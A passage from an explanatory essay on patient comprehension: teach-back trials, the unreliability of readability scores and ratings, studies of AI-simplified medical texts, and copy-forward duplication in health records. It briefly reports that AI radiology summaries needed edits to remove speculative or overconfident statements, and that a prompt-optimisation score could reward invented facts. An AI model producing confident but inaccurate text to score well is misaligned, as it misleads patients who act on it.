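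Coleman advises clinicians to present teach-back as a check on how clearly they have spoken. Presented this way, it is less like the tests that some of the adults in Dundee remembered from school, where teachers had humiliated them for reading badly.

Teach-back can catch mistakes that patients don't notice and confusion that they hide. It worked very well in the short term in one emergency department in Delft, the Netherlands. *The impact of teach-back on patient recall and understanding of discharge information* (Mahajan, Hogewoning and colleagues, 2020) compared two groups of patients there. The first 239 had an ordinary discharge conversation with a doctor. For the next 244, a nurse also did teach-back after the doctor had left. A researcher then asked all the patients about their diagnosis, treatment, follow-up and reasons to return, and asked again by phone two to four days later.

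| Patients with a gap | Ordinary discharge | With teach-back |
|---|---|---|
| On any topic, at discharge | 49.0% | 11.9% |
| On any topic, 2–4 days later | 53.1% | 34.1% |
| On when to return, at discharge | 41.3% | 8.1% |
| On when to return, 2–4 days later | 51.4% | 30.1% |

On any topic, the advantage of teach-back shrank from 37 percentage points to 19 within a few days. In average scores, it fell from 0.77 standard deviations to 0.49, which is still a moderate effect. The later figures are probably a fairer test because, at discharge, the researcher asked about the same four topics patients had just rehearsed with the nurse, so some of the early advantage may have come from practice.

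Mahajan and colleagues did not assign patients to the groups at random. The first group was more likely to leave at busy times (68% versus 44%), although adjusting for this did not change the results much. The researchers and patients all knew who had received teach-back.

The teach-back conversation added an average of 1 minute 39 seconds to an ordinary discharge of about 3 minutes. A department that sent 30 patients home in a day would need about 50 extra minutes of nurses' time. That is not much time if it prevents even a few dangerous mistakes, but a busy department has to find it every day.

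Results from randomized trials are more mixed. The most recent review, *Teach-Back-Based Interventions for Parents and Caregivers in Pediatric Healthcare* (Şenol, Ozcelik and Avcı, 2026), covers nine trials with 1,299 participants. Its strongest evidence, rated as moderate-certainty, is that programmes including teach-back help parents give children the right dose of medicine. In one trial with 198 caregivers, those who received picture-based instructions, a dosing demonstration and teach-back made fewer dosing errors at home about two days later. The evidence was weaker for parents' knowledge of medicines, and weaker still or inconsistent for asthma, diabetes and dental care.

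Most of these programmes combined teach-back with other help, so the trials can't show how much teach-back contributed. In one trial that came closer to isolating its effect, staff used visual aids to show 85 caregivers how much fluoride toothpaste to put on a young child's brush, and about half of the caregivers also did teach-back. Those caregivers did not get significantly closer to the recommended amount than the others. The task was simple, and the visual aids may have left little to correct.

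Şenol and colleagues also cite a 2026 meta-analysis of randomized trials in which teach-back improved people's confidence in managing their health and some of their health behaviours, but its effects on knowledge varied. *Use of the Teach-Back Method in Adults with Cardiovascular Disease* reports that heart patients' knowledge and self-care improved most consistently, and readmissions less consistently. Coleman's lecture cites reductions in readmissions of up to 45%, which looks like the top of a wide range.

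Patients don't always like teach-back. *Scoping Review of Adult Emergency Department Discharge Interventions* (Gorlick, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) found seven studies of it in emergency departments, which together pointed to better comprehension and recall but lower satisfaction. In one, patients found it condescending. Coleman cites other research in which patients generally accepted it and were more satisfied, so the reaction may depend on how clinicians ask. Still, a hospital that judged its discharge conversations by satisfaction alone might drop a practice that helped its patients understand.

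Few doctors seem to use teach-back routinely. *Utilizing the "teach-back" method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* cites a 2021 survey in which 17% of doctors training in internal medicine said they regularly asked patients to explain their discharge plans.

Teach-back can miss things because it checks only what someone has explained. In Delft, 37% of patients heard nothing at discharge about when to return. The researchers didn't test those patients on that topic, so the low rate of gaps after teach-back doesn't mean that everyone knew when to come back. A patient may also repeat an instruction accurately without being able to use it, so asking what they would do in a particular situation is a better test.

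### What questions can still reveal

Some confused patients do ask questions, and those questions are useful. When most confused patients would ask, a lack of questions is informative too, as the first section's example showed. This is realistic for some kinds of gap, such as an appointment letter that leaves out the time. Most patients will notice and many will call, so a lack of calls is good evidence that the letter includes the time. But if the letter clearly states a wrong instruction about a medicine, patients have no reason to call.

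The content of questions is often more useful than their number. If six of the clinic's ten callers ask what "fasting" means, the clinic should explain the word, even without knowing how many other patients were confused. A sudden rise in calls is also a useful warning if the clinic hasn't changed its phone service or started seeing more patients. Each confused caller has at least one gap in understanding, so the number of confused callers is a minimum for the number of gaps.

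But a clinic that improves its letters only in response to questions will miss some problems. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that patients mostly want to know about their diagnosis and treatment, and may not think to ask about situations that haven't happened yet. Instructions about when to return could therefore stay unclear for years, even though patients in both Ottawa and Delft misunderstood these more often than anything else. Patients with better health literacy would also ask a disproportionate share of the questions, so the clinic would tend to fix the sentences that bothered them.

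Question counts are riskiest when used to compare two versions of a letter, because a rewrite can change how many gaps in their understanding patients notice as well as how many they have. The same applies to comparing two AI assistants when one sounds more certain than the other. A count is more persuasive alongside a measure that doesn't depend on patients speaking up, such as readmissions, which fell after the hospital simplified its information for injured patients.

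The clinic could also phone patients. In Ottawa, 45% of patients with household incomes below $25,000 had a serious gap in their understanding of their diagnosis, compared with 16% of those with incomes above $90,000. When Sheikh and colleagues asked patients how they would like to receive their instructions, about a fifth of the lowest-income group chose a follow-up call from a nurse, and nobody with a higher income did.

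## Readability scores, ratings and tested comprehension

A clinic that uses AI to rewrite its letters needs to know whether patients understand the new versions better. Readability scores and a few people's ratings of clarity take less time than testing patients, but they aren't reliable ways to choose between two texts. When researchers have tested readers, AI rewrites of technical documents have usually improved comprehension, sometimes by a lot. Results are mixed when the AI text is compared with a summary that a person wrote for the general public.

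### How a readability formula works

The Flesch-Kincaid grade level estimates how many years of American schooling a reader needs to follow a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Suppose a doctor wants a patient on a beta blocker to skip a dose whenever their pulse is very slow. The doctor could write "Hold the drug if your rate is low" or "Do not take the tablet if your heart is beating fewer than fifty times a minute."

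| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold the drug..." | 8 | 8 | −0.7 |
| "Do not take the tablet..." | 16 | 21 | 6.1 |

The first sentence's grade is 0.39 × 8 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59 = −0.67, which is below the first year of school. But in hospitals, to "hold" a drug means not to give it, and a patient could easily think it means to keep taking the drug. The patient also has to guess that "rate" means heart rate, and how low is too low. All of this is clear from the second sentence, yet its grade is almost seven years higher. About half of the difference comes from its length and half from five two-syllable words, such as "tablet" and "minute".

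The formula uses only averages, so a longer text gets the same grade if its sentences and words are similar. It also doesn't measure whether the text contains the facts its reader needs.

### Scores and human judgments

Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, tested whether readability formulas agree with people's judgments. They reviewed 18 papers on plain language summaries (summaries of technical texts for readers without training in the field) and found that Flesch-Kincaid was the most popular readability measure. They then compared eight formulas' scores for 60 summaries of scientific papers with people's ratings of how easy the summaries were to read.

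The correlation between Flesch-Kincaid and the ratings was 0.16. The best formula, Dale-Chall, which checks for familiar words, reached 0.37. Five language models that rated the same summaries did better, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.56. With so few summaries, the true correlation for Flesch-Kincaid could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4, so its rank among the formulas is uncertain. The ratings measured perceived reading ease, so a formula that matched them perfectly could still be a poor guide to tested comprehension.

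Two examples from Cachola and colleagues show how the Flesch-Kincaid formula goes wrong. A children's summary about wind power got a grade of 16.5, the level of a college graduate, probably because of long words like "electricity". A medical abstract about bile acids in patients with jaundice got a grade of 10, even though it is full of abbreviations such as "GCDC", which are short but mean nothing to most readers. Across ten collections of texts, only the children's summaries had a lower average grade than abstracts of computer science papers. All six collections intended for a general audience had a higher one. Cachola and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using Flesch-Kincaid for plain language summaries.

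AI-written text often scores well on these formulas. In *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, AI summaries of cancer research had a median Flesch Reading Ease of 42.3, compared with 28.8 for a separate collection of human-written summaries (higher scores mean easier text). But in *Not too long do read* (2025), very short AI summaries of scientific papers scored as harder to read than human-written ones, and even harder than the original abstracts, on all seven formulas used.

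### Judgments in place of tests

Many evaluations of AI-simplified text rely on readability scores and opinions without testing comprehension. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* (Rust, Frings and colleagues, 2025) evaluated GPT-4o's rewrites of 20 real discharge summaries of heart patients in Germany. Twelve physicians rated whether patients would be able to understand the rewrites. They agreed or strongly agreed that patients would in 88% of ratings when GPT-4o had rewritten each summary in one go, and in 97% when it had worked section by section.

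No patient read either version. The physicians already knew the medical terms and had just read the original, so they would have had difficulty noticing what might confuse someone else. The section-by-section version had a median of 866 words, three times the original's 287, so a patient who could understand each paragraph might still stop reading before the one about medication.

A results section's heading can also be misleading. *Optimization of University Counseling Consent Forms With Large Language Models* has a section called "Reading Comprehension", but it reports only perceived comprehension. Ten readers rated consent forms for comprehensibility, giving GPT-5's version 3.76 and the original 2.93. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers favoured AI simplifications over the originals for understanding in 73 of 92 judgments,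 but the study did not test whether they understood the simplifications better.

*Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* (Naidu, Muthyala and colleagues, 2026) reviews 49 studies. AI usually lowered the reading level of radiology texts by two to six grades, but only one randomized trial directly assessed what patients understood. Patients in that trial understood more with AI summaries. However, staff had to edit 80% of the summaries substantially, often to remove speculative or overconfident statements, and patients waited days for the corrected versions.

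*Accuracy, readability, and understandability of large language models for prostate cancer information* reports a study in which the same people rated texts and answered a question about each one. ChatGPT simplified its own answers on nine topics, lowering their average Flesch-Kincaid grade from 12.8 to 7.4. Of 514 readers, at least 89.5% called each simplified answer clear, but the share who understood it correctly ranged from 63.0% to 87.4%, depending on the answer. For the least understood answer, then, at least a quarter of all readers called the text clear and misunderstood it.

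### Equal ratings, different comprehension

*Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human summaries on readability, ratings and tested comprehension. The study used 50 abstracts from biomedical journals, each with a plain language summary by a human writer. GPT-4 wrote six more summaries of each abstract, each from a different prompt. One prompt set no criteria, four each asked for one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness to the abstract), and the last asked for all four.

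The 150 readers had no medical training and worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. They didn't know where the summaries came from. With the summary still in front of them, they answered three multiple-choice questions about why the researchers did the work, how they did it and what they found. They also rated the summary and later wrote down what they remembered.

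The AI summaries scored as significantly easier to read than the human summaries on all three readability formulas, including Flesch-Kincaid, and readers rated the two about the same. Yet readers answered significantly more questions correctly after reading the human summaries. Guo and colleagues charted the accuracies without printing the figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. Recall did not differ significantly. The summaries from the prompt that asked for simplicity received the lowest reader ratings for simplicity.

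The human summaries that beat GPT-4 were fairly technical. They came from a collection called CELLS, which Cachola and colleagues consider poorly suited to research on plain language. Their best language-model judge gave CELLS 2.23 out of 5 for readability, only slightly more than the 1.99 it gave ordinary medical abstracts.

One possible explanation is how the test questions were written. Another language model, Llama 3, drafted them, and the researchers reviewed them but don't specify which text Llama 3 worked from. If it used the human summary, some questions may have asked about details that GPT-4 had reasonably left out. A reader would get those questions wrong even after understanding every sentence.

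### What the ratings and automatic scores predicted

In this experiment, readers who rated a summary more highly also tended to answer more questions correctly. Guo and colleagues analyzed the 459 responses that passed an attention check and were not unusually fast or slow, adjusting for differences between people and between abstracts. All five kinds of rating predicted accuracy. A rating one standard deviation higher was associated with accuracy roughly 4 or 5 percentage points higher. The link was strongest for faithfulness and for whether the summary gave enough background, and weakest for simplicity.

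This is compatible with the finding that readers rated AI and human summaries alike but understood the human ones better, because the link between ratings and comprehension was weak. Suppose that accuracy varies between readers with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is typical for a test of three questions. A slope of 4.5 points then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.15. If one summary led to 8 percentage points more correct answers than another, its ratings should be only 0.15 × 8/30, or 0.04, standard deviations higher, which is a few hundredths of a point on a five-point scale. A clinic would need ratings from thousands of readers to detect that difference, and it could test those readers' comprehension instead.

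Readers' opinions of their own knowledge were also a poor guide to their comprehension. Those who called themselves experts on a summary's topic did worst on the questions. Only 21% got more than two right, compared with 53% of people who had never encountered the topic. The self-described experts also tended to spend less time on the task.

Guo and colleagues tested ten automatic measures as well, though not the readability formulas. Among the careful responses, only one of the ten clearly predicted comprehension. It is called QAEval, and it works in three steps:

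1. A program writes questions and answers based on a reference text, in this case the human summary.
2. A second program tries to answer those questions using only the new summary.
3. The score is higher when its answers match the originals.

In this group, two measures of coherence, which estimate how well each sentence fits the topic or the sentences before it, fell just short of significance as predictors of comprehension. BLEU and ROUGE, which count words and phrases shared with the human summary, did not predict it. In the full set of 1,346 responses, QAEval, both coherence measures, ROUGE and BERTScore (which compares meanings) were significant. The QAEval result suggests that readers did better partly because a summary contained the answers, which fits the possibility that missing content explains some of GPT-4's disadvantage.

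### Google's tuned prompt

Google ran the largest test of AI simplification, reported in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wanted to make difficult texts easier without losing information. Before involving any readers, they used automatic scores to improve their prompt for simplifying text with a Gemini model.

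They had 123 short passages, averaging about 60 words. In each round, the model simplified them using the current prompt. A second Gemini model rated each result for readability from 1 to 10. Its instructions had themselves been refined by comparing its ratings with people's judgments of 129 pairs of texts. A third model broke the original into separate claims, looked for each one in the simplified version and counted errors. An invented fact cost 4 points, a missing claim 2 and a lost detail 1, for example. Guidroz and colleagues divided the total by 10 and subtracted it:

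prompt score = average readability − average error points / 10

In each round, another Gemini model then rewrote the prompt to raise this score. The researchers stopped after 824 rounds, when the score had levelled off. They then chose one of the best prompts by hand and added four examples.

This formula penalizes errors very little. A version of a passage that rates 8 for readability but contains an invented fact would score 8 − 0.4 = 7.6, while an error-free version that rates 7 would score 7, so the process would select the version with the invented fact. A prompt optimized this way could easily have produced text that was pleasant to read but inaccurate.

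The researchers were therefore right to test people. They randomly assigned 4,563 adults to read original texts, simplified ones or both, on subjects in which the readers had no training. For each of the 31 texts, the researchers wrote two questions without seeing the simplified version. When readers could look back at the text, accuracy was 44.3% with the originals and 48.2% with the simplified versions. The gain was 14.6 percentage points for biomedical articles, 5.5 for finance, 3.8 for aerospace and computer science, and 3.5 for law. The overall improvement was about the same when readers could no longer see the text.

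Even with simplified texts, people got more than half of the questions wrong. Each question had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. If everyone who didn't know an answer guessed at random, simplification raised the share who knew it from about 30% to 35%. The participants were paid and had little reason to care about the texts, which probably lowered their scores. Someone trying to understand their own diagnosis might read more carefully and benefit more, or might need less help.

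Confidence rose too, by 0.24 on a scale from −2 to 2, and ratings of how easy the task was rose by 0.33 on a similar scale. These gains can't be compared with percentage points of accuracy. Confidence increased significantly for biology and for literature and philosophy, which are not among the four areas where Guidroz and colleagues report better accuracy, so some readers probably felt surer of their answers without understanding more. The researchers conclude that higher confidence is not a good proxy for better comprehension.

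The question with the largest improvement, 38 percentage points, was about a lung disease. The original passage mentions "emphysematous destruction of lung parenchyma" and "diffuse interstitial fibrosis". The simplified version explains that emphysema damages the air sacs in the lungs and that fibrosis is scarring. But its first sentence describes the disease as becoming more common, while the original calls it "increasingly recognized", meaning that doctors identify it more often. The question was about what happens to the lungs, so readers could answer it correctly and still come away with a false belief about how common the disease is becoming.

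Optimizing a proxy did not harm comprehension here, which is consistent with premise 3 of the argument in the first section, because that premise is only that such optimization can cause harm. Guidroz and colleagues tested only the final prompt on people, so nobody knows whether the last few hundred rounds helped readers or just raised the score.

### An AI discharge letter

Discharge letters are a good test for AI because hospitals write them largely for other doctors, but patients have to act on them. For *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026) wrote a typical hospital letter in Italian, asked GPT-4 to make it more accessible, and used the result unedited. In one study, 341 adults recruited through social media read one of the two versions. In the other, 791 medical and nursing students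 in Turin read either a longer letter or its AI version.

| Measure | Original letter | AI letter |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension, general adults (median, out of 5) | 2 | 4 |
| Comprehension, students (median, out of 6) | 3 | 4 |
| Readability index, general adults' letter (higher is easier) | 49.9 | 48.6 |
| Readability index, students' letter (higher is easier) | 48.7 | 49.1 |

Comprehension improved considerably, but the readability index barely changed. In the general sample, the AI letter scored as very slightly harder to read. The prompt had asked for clearer organization and explicit explanations as well as simpler language, and a formula based on word and sentence length can't measure organization or explanation. The benefit was largest for people without a healthcare background, whose median score rose from 1 to 3.5. With the AI letter, they did at least as well as people with a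 healthcare background did with the original (median 3).

The general readers also rated their agreement that they could follow the instructions without seeking further explanation. The median rating was 2 out of 5 for the original letter and 4 for the AI version. Readers who feel able to do this would presumably phone the hospital less. They also understood the AI version better, so improved comprehension would explain much of any such drop in calls, as the rival hypothesis predicts.

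In both studies, the AI letter made no significant difference to whether readers could identify the date of the follow-up appointment. Simplification may have had little effect because a date looks the same in plain and technical language. But readers who felt able to manage without further explanation were no more likely to know when to come back, and someone with the wrong date in mind has no reason to call.

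One weakness of the design is that Bert and colleagues assigned people to a letter by whether their age was odd or even, instead of at random. This seems unlikely to affect how well people understand a letter, and the two groups were mostly similar. More people in the AI group had worked or studied in healthcare, but the advantage remained after adjusting for this.

Missing data are a bigger concern, because about 26% of the general sample didn't finish the comprehension questions. The share was almost identical for the two letters, which makes a serious distortion less likely. Bert and colleagues calculated what would happen if everyone who dropped out of the AI group had scored 0 and everyone who dropped out of the other group had scored 5. The AI group's average advantage of 1.52 points would become a disadvantage of 0.17. That scenario is extremely unlikely, so the improvement is probably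 real, though its size is less certain.

Each study used one invented letter, and the readers weren't patients who had to follow it. Another hospital's letter might already be clearer, or be harder for GPT-4 to rewrite accurately. The data are from 2023. Current models are several generations newer and may do better, but these results can't show by how much.

### Five kinds of medical document

*Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* (Stephan, Schumacher and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of these problems. It used five real, anonymized German documents: an MRI report, a CT report, an operation report, a pathology report and a discharge summary. A computer randomly assigned 576 patients without medical training to read one document, either as a doctor had written it or as ChatGPT had simplified it. Readers answered the same five questions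 whichever version they had seen.

Readers understood the simplified texts significantly better than the originals. They answered 80.3% of questions about the simplified MRI report correctly, compared with 53.7% for the original. Ratings for clarity, structure and usefulness also rose, and the average Flesch Reading Ease score increased from 22.9 to 48.4.

Some readers again dropped out before finishing the questions, 21% of those with simplified texts and 27% of those with originals. If people who couldn't understand the original were the most likely to give up, the true benefit could be larger than reported. The researchers had ChatGPT simplify each document ten times and found no missing medical content in any version, but the version they tested was still one they had checked. A hospital sending thousands of letters automatically might not be able to check each one. As with the Turin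 letters, there was only one document of each type, so the improvement for MRI reports in general could be quite different.

### More contests with human summaries

Comparing AI text with a hospital letter mostly shows that the letter was hard to read. A good human summary is a harder comparison, and later evidence is more favorable to AI than the experiment by Guo and colleagues.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and summaries from Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's summaries are plainer than those in CELLS, scoring 3.49 out of 5 with Cachola and colleagues' best language-model judge. Fifty people without medical training first read three Cochrane summaries. For three other medical topics, they asked a chatbot at least three questions about the scientific abstract, and GPT-5.2 then wrote each person a new summary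 based on that conversation.

Average comprehension was 9.83 points with the AI summaries and 9.03 with the human ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the AI summaries and 13 did worse, mostly by a single point. Readers also rated the AI summaries higher on all nine qualities they were asked about. But individual ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension (no stronger than 0.08 in either direction), an even weaker link than Guo and colleagues found.

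The summaries alone may not explain the improvement. Everyone read the human summaries first, so practice could have helped them with the AI summaries, although Chan and colleagues found no steady improvement within either half. More importantly, people discussed the topic with a chatbot before they read the AI summary, so they had spent longer on it and had been able to clear up whatever confused them. Asking questions may therefore have improved comprehension as much as the summary did. An experiment in which people questioned a chatbot and then read the Cochrane summary would help to separate the two effects.

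When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a profile of each reader in separate automatic tests, its tailored summaries covered 56% of the questions readers had asked, up from 43%. But the share of its added explanations that a search of medical literature could support fell from 64% to 51%. The search retrieved only five passages, so an unsupported explanation isn't necessarily false, but the comprehension test would not have revealed any false ones.

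*From complexity to clarity* also reports better results for AI text. It compares GPT's summaries with the short significance statements that authors in the journal *PNAS* write for readers outside their field. People who read the GPT summaries did better on an overall measure of comprehension, and the difference was clearest when they summarized the science in their own words. However, language models graded the accuracy of the readers' summaries, and they might give higher scores to wording that resembles AI text.

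In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, 13 assessors gave the AI summaries a median readability rating two points higher than the human-written ones. They judged the AI summaries' level of detail satisfactory in about half of their assessments and too superficial in most of the others. The study did not test what readers learned from the summaries.

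### Why the results differ

Three of the experiments measured readability, ratings and comprehension together, with a different combination of results each time:

| Experiment | AI text compared with | Readability score | Ratings | Tested comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Human summaries | Easier | About the same | Lower |
| Bert and colleagues | Hospital letter | About the same | Higher | Higher |
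| Stephan and colleagues | Doctors' reports | Easier | Higher | Higher |

Choosing by readability score would have meant picking the wrong text in the first experiment, and the score did not differ between texts in the second. Ratings were a better guide because they rose whenever comprehension improved, but they did not reflect the drop in comprehension in the first experiment.

Much of the pattern makes sense if comprehension depends on two things, whether the text contains a fact and whether the reader can extract it:

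share of facts understood = P(text contains the fact) × P(reader understands it, if it is there)

Simplification tends to raise the second probability and can lower the first. Here are some invented figures:

| Text | Contains the fact | Reader understands it | Facts understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical original | 100% | 45% | 45% |
| Human summary | 95% | 75% | 71% |
| AI summary that omits more | 80% | 80% | 64% |
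| AI summary that omits less | 95% | 80% | 76% |

Readers score much higher on comprehension tests with the AI summary than with the technical original, because the original is so difficult that losing some facts hardly matters. They score lower than readers of the human summary, which omits less, even though the AI summary's sentences are easier to understand. Readers may still rate the two summaries equally highly, because they don't notice that facts they never knew about are missing. If a better model kept more of the content, its summary would outscore the human one too.

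This explanation fits the success of QAEval, the complaints about superficial summaries and the large gains in Mainz, where the researchers had confirmed that nothing was missing. It is still a hypothesis because none of the experiments varied omissions and difficulty separately. The newer model, the conversations with a chatbot and the different tests could also explain why Chan and colleagues got a better result for AI than Guo and colleagues did.

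The choice of questions therefore affects which text scores higher. If a clinic writes its questions from the AI letter, readers can get full marks even when that letter leaves out the warning about stopping a beta blocker suddenly. Questions written from the original may penalize the AI letter for omitting a laboratory value that no patient needs. It is better to decide, before looking at either version, what patients must know or do, and to base the questions on that.

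## Complete-looking records and answers

A text can contain every fact its reader needs and still be hard to use. Medical notes, for example, grew long and repetitive well before AI systems began writing them, partly because of copy-forward, in which a clinician copies text from an earlier note into a new one. There is strong evidence that this makes notes bulky and some evidence that copied text is often wrong, but much less evidence that it harms patients. In the largest set of experiments on ready-made AI answers, people gained shallower knowledge from AI summaries than from web searches, but two smaller studies found no such loss.

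### What "complete" can mean

Suppose a surgeon opens a patient's record just before an operation to check whether the patient takes a blood thinner, which would make bleeding harder to stop. In the broadest sense, the record is complete if it contains everything staff have ever written about the patient. By a more practical standard, it is complete if it contains what the surgeon needs, in this case an up-to-date list of drugs. By the strictest standard, the surgeon must also be able to find and use that list in the few minutes available.

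These standards can conflict. Twenty pages of old blood results bring the record closer to containing everything, but they make the drug list harder to find. The extra thickness may also make the record look more thorough to someone who hasn't read it.

The texts in the previous section were mostly short, so the main risks were that they left out a fact or that the reader didn't understand one. A long record adds the risk that the reader understands everything they read but never reaches the sentence they need.

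### How notes grew

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed 104 million notes that staff at one American hospital system wrote between 2015 and 2020. They counted a word as duplicated if it was part of a run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the 33 billion words were duplicated. Staff had reused their own text for 54.1% of the duplicated words and a colleague's for the rest.

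Doctors, nurses and therapists all wrote notes with a lot of duplicate text, so a few careless people can't explain it. The method misses paraphrases, so the true amount of repetition is probably higher, although some text that seemed to come from colleagues may have come from shared templates. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, but part of that rise may be an artefact, because the collection began in January 2015 and text copied from 2014 notes counted as new.

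A doctor whose ten patients have records of typical length has about 43,000 words to read, or 85 single-spaced pages.

Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021), in *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, studied 2.7 million notes from office visits at a medical center in Oregon. They defined redundancy as the share of a note's words that matched, in the same order, the author's previous note on that patient. Multiplying the typical length by the typical redundancy gives a rough idea of how much text was new:

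| Typical note | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 401 | 642 |
| Redundancy | 47.9% | 58.8% |
| Repeated words (estimate) | 192 | 378 |
| New words (estimate) | 209 | 264 |

By 2018, notes were 60% longer, an increase of 241 words, and almost 11 percentage points more redundant. They probably also contained more new information, but only about 55 more words of it. The 55-word estimate is rough because Rule and colleagues could calculate redundancy only when the same author had written the patient's previous note.

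Templates were the main source of text in these notes. In 2018, they produced 55.9% of the average note, while typing produced 29.4% and copying 14.7%. A template can automatically insert a whole medication list, or a default finding such as "heart sounds normal" when nobody listened to the heart. A form with every field filled in looks complete, but a reader can't tell which findings came from an examination.

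### One statement in five notes

Copying can also make one observation look like several. In an invented example, a doctor asks a patient on Monday whether they take blood thinners, and the patient says no. On Tuesday evening, a heart specialist prescribes one and adds it to the drug list.

| Day | Text in the note | What the author did | Correct that day? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | "No blood thinners" | Asked the patient | Yes |
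| Tuesday | "No blood thinners" | Copied Monday's note | Yes |
| Wednesday | "No blood thinners" | Copied Tuesday's note | No |
| Thursday | "No blood thinners" | Copied Wednesday's note | No |
| Friday | "No blood thinners" | Copied Thursday's note | No |

On Saturday, a surgeon finds the drug on the list but sees five notes that contradict it, and may conclude that the list is wrong.

Nobody checked the drug list after Monday, so the later notes add nothing to what the first doctor knew. But a surgeon who assumes that a separate check was made for each of the last three notes will find them very convincing. If each check had a 10% chance of missing the new drug, all three would miss it only once in 1,000 times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The repetition also makes the surgeon less likely to phone a colleague and ask.

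*Guidelines for Patient-Centered Documentation in the Era of Open Notes* (Vanka, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with patients and doctors about medical notes, which American patients can now read online. One patient who had been trying to get mistakes corrected said they remained because "everyone has assumed the person before them has done it, and it's accurate". The guidelines advise clinicians to verify a patient's history before recording it.

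*Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes two real cases. In one, doctors in several departments repeated the same mistake about a patient's gastroenterologist for seven years. In the other, a hospital admission note included a plan to give the patient heparin to prevent blood clots. Staff copied the plan into the notes for four days in a row, but nobody ordered the drug, and the patient later returned to hospital with a clot in the lungs. Anyone who read those notes would have had little reason to ask whether the patient was getting heparin.

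### Errors in an intensive care unit

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,127 notes written in one intensive care unit between 2017 and 2022, and measured how often copied text is wrong. Residents (doctors in training) wrote most of the detailed notes. Copied text grew from 42% to 56% of their notes, while text they typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%.

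One reviewer checked the copied text in a random sample of 180 residents' notes from 2022 against drug charts, scan reports and signed orders. The final analysis covered 173 notes and found 521 errors, an average of about three per note. Of those notes, 149 (86%) had at least one error.

| Type of error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 320 | The plan leaves out an antibiotic that is on the drug chart |
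| Commission | 143 | The note has a sedating drug on hold, but the patient is still getting it |
| Temporal | 58 | The note describes a heart drug as stopping, but staff have restarted it |

Grattan and colleagues did not separate errors that copying created from errors it passed on. Temporal errors, in which a statement has gone out of date, come closest to the second group. They made up 11% of all errors and were somewhat more common in notes with more copied text (a correlation of 0.22). But 11% probably underestimates the errors that copying passed on, because errors of commission can also be copied. In one example, a doctor carried forward the phrase "No new imaging" from a note written two days earlier, although the patient had had two scans in the past 24 hours.

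Omissions, which are hard for a reader to notice, made up 61% of the errors. Copying may not have caused most of the omissions. Notes with more copied text did not have more of them, and the researchers did not check typed text for comparison. They also hid typed and templated text during the review, so an action that a doctor had typed elsewhere in the note might have counted as missing. The 86% figure is a good reason to distrust these notes, but it doesn't show how many errors copying adds.

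However, the reviewer probably missed some errors in the copied text. Nothing else in the record would show, for instance, whether a patient had complained of pain that morning.

### Why clinicians copy

Steinkamp and colleagues describe copying as a rational response to badly designed software. Most American record systems require a new document for each visit, or each day in hospital, and a separate one for each author. A doctor who wants an important fact to stay visible has to write it again or copy it.

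A surgeon who reads ten random pages of a 40-page record has a 25% chance of finding a fact that appears on only one page. If colleagues have copied the fact so that it appears on ten pages, the chance is about 96%. In practice, readers usually start with the latest note, so copying a fact into that note helps even more. But a copied entry such as "No blood thinners" stays just as easy to find after it is no longer true.

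The alternative to repetition is often what Steinkamp and colleagues call scatter, which they measured by how many notes a reader would have to open to find 500 words of new text. Notes on phone calls contain little duplicate text, but they average only 42 new words each, so the reader would need about 12 of them. A single hospital admission note averages 798 new words. Daily progress notes are highly repetitive, but they keep most of the relevant information in one place. If a hospital banned copying without making other changes, its notes could become shorter, but readers could miss more facts.

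Billing may also encourage length. Rule and colleagues found that notes were 28% longer for visits billed at the fourth of five levels than at the third, after adjusting for several other factors. A complicated visit can justify both a higher bill and a longer note, so this doesn't prove that doctors pad notes to charge more. In *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2019), Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol observe that American notes are much longer than those in other developed countries, and that doctors increasingly have to write them for purposes other than care.

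Workload seems to matter only a little. On days when intensive care residents had more notes to write, the share of copied text was barely higher (a correlation of 0.07), while the share of templated text rose more clearly (0.23).

Copying may not save time overall, either. Grattan and colleagues cite research from outpatient clinics in which it did not help doctors finish their records sooner and was sometimes associated with more after-hours work. Many clinicians still believe its benefits outweigh its risks and don't want to lose it.

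There are ways to keep the useful part of copying. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest a shared document that the whole team edits, with a history of changes, so that each fact appears once and readers can see who last updated it. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues cite a test in which a prototype that highlighted new text in notes saved clinicians time. Rule and colleagues cite a study at several hospitals in which a better template and some training led residents to write shorter, higher-quality notes.

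### How much harm copying does

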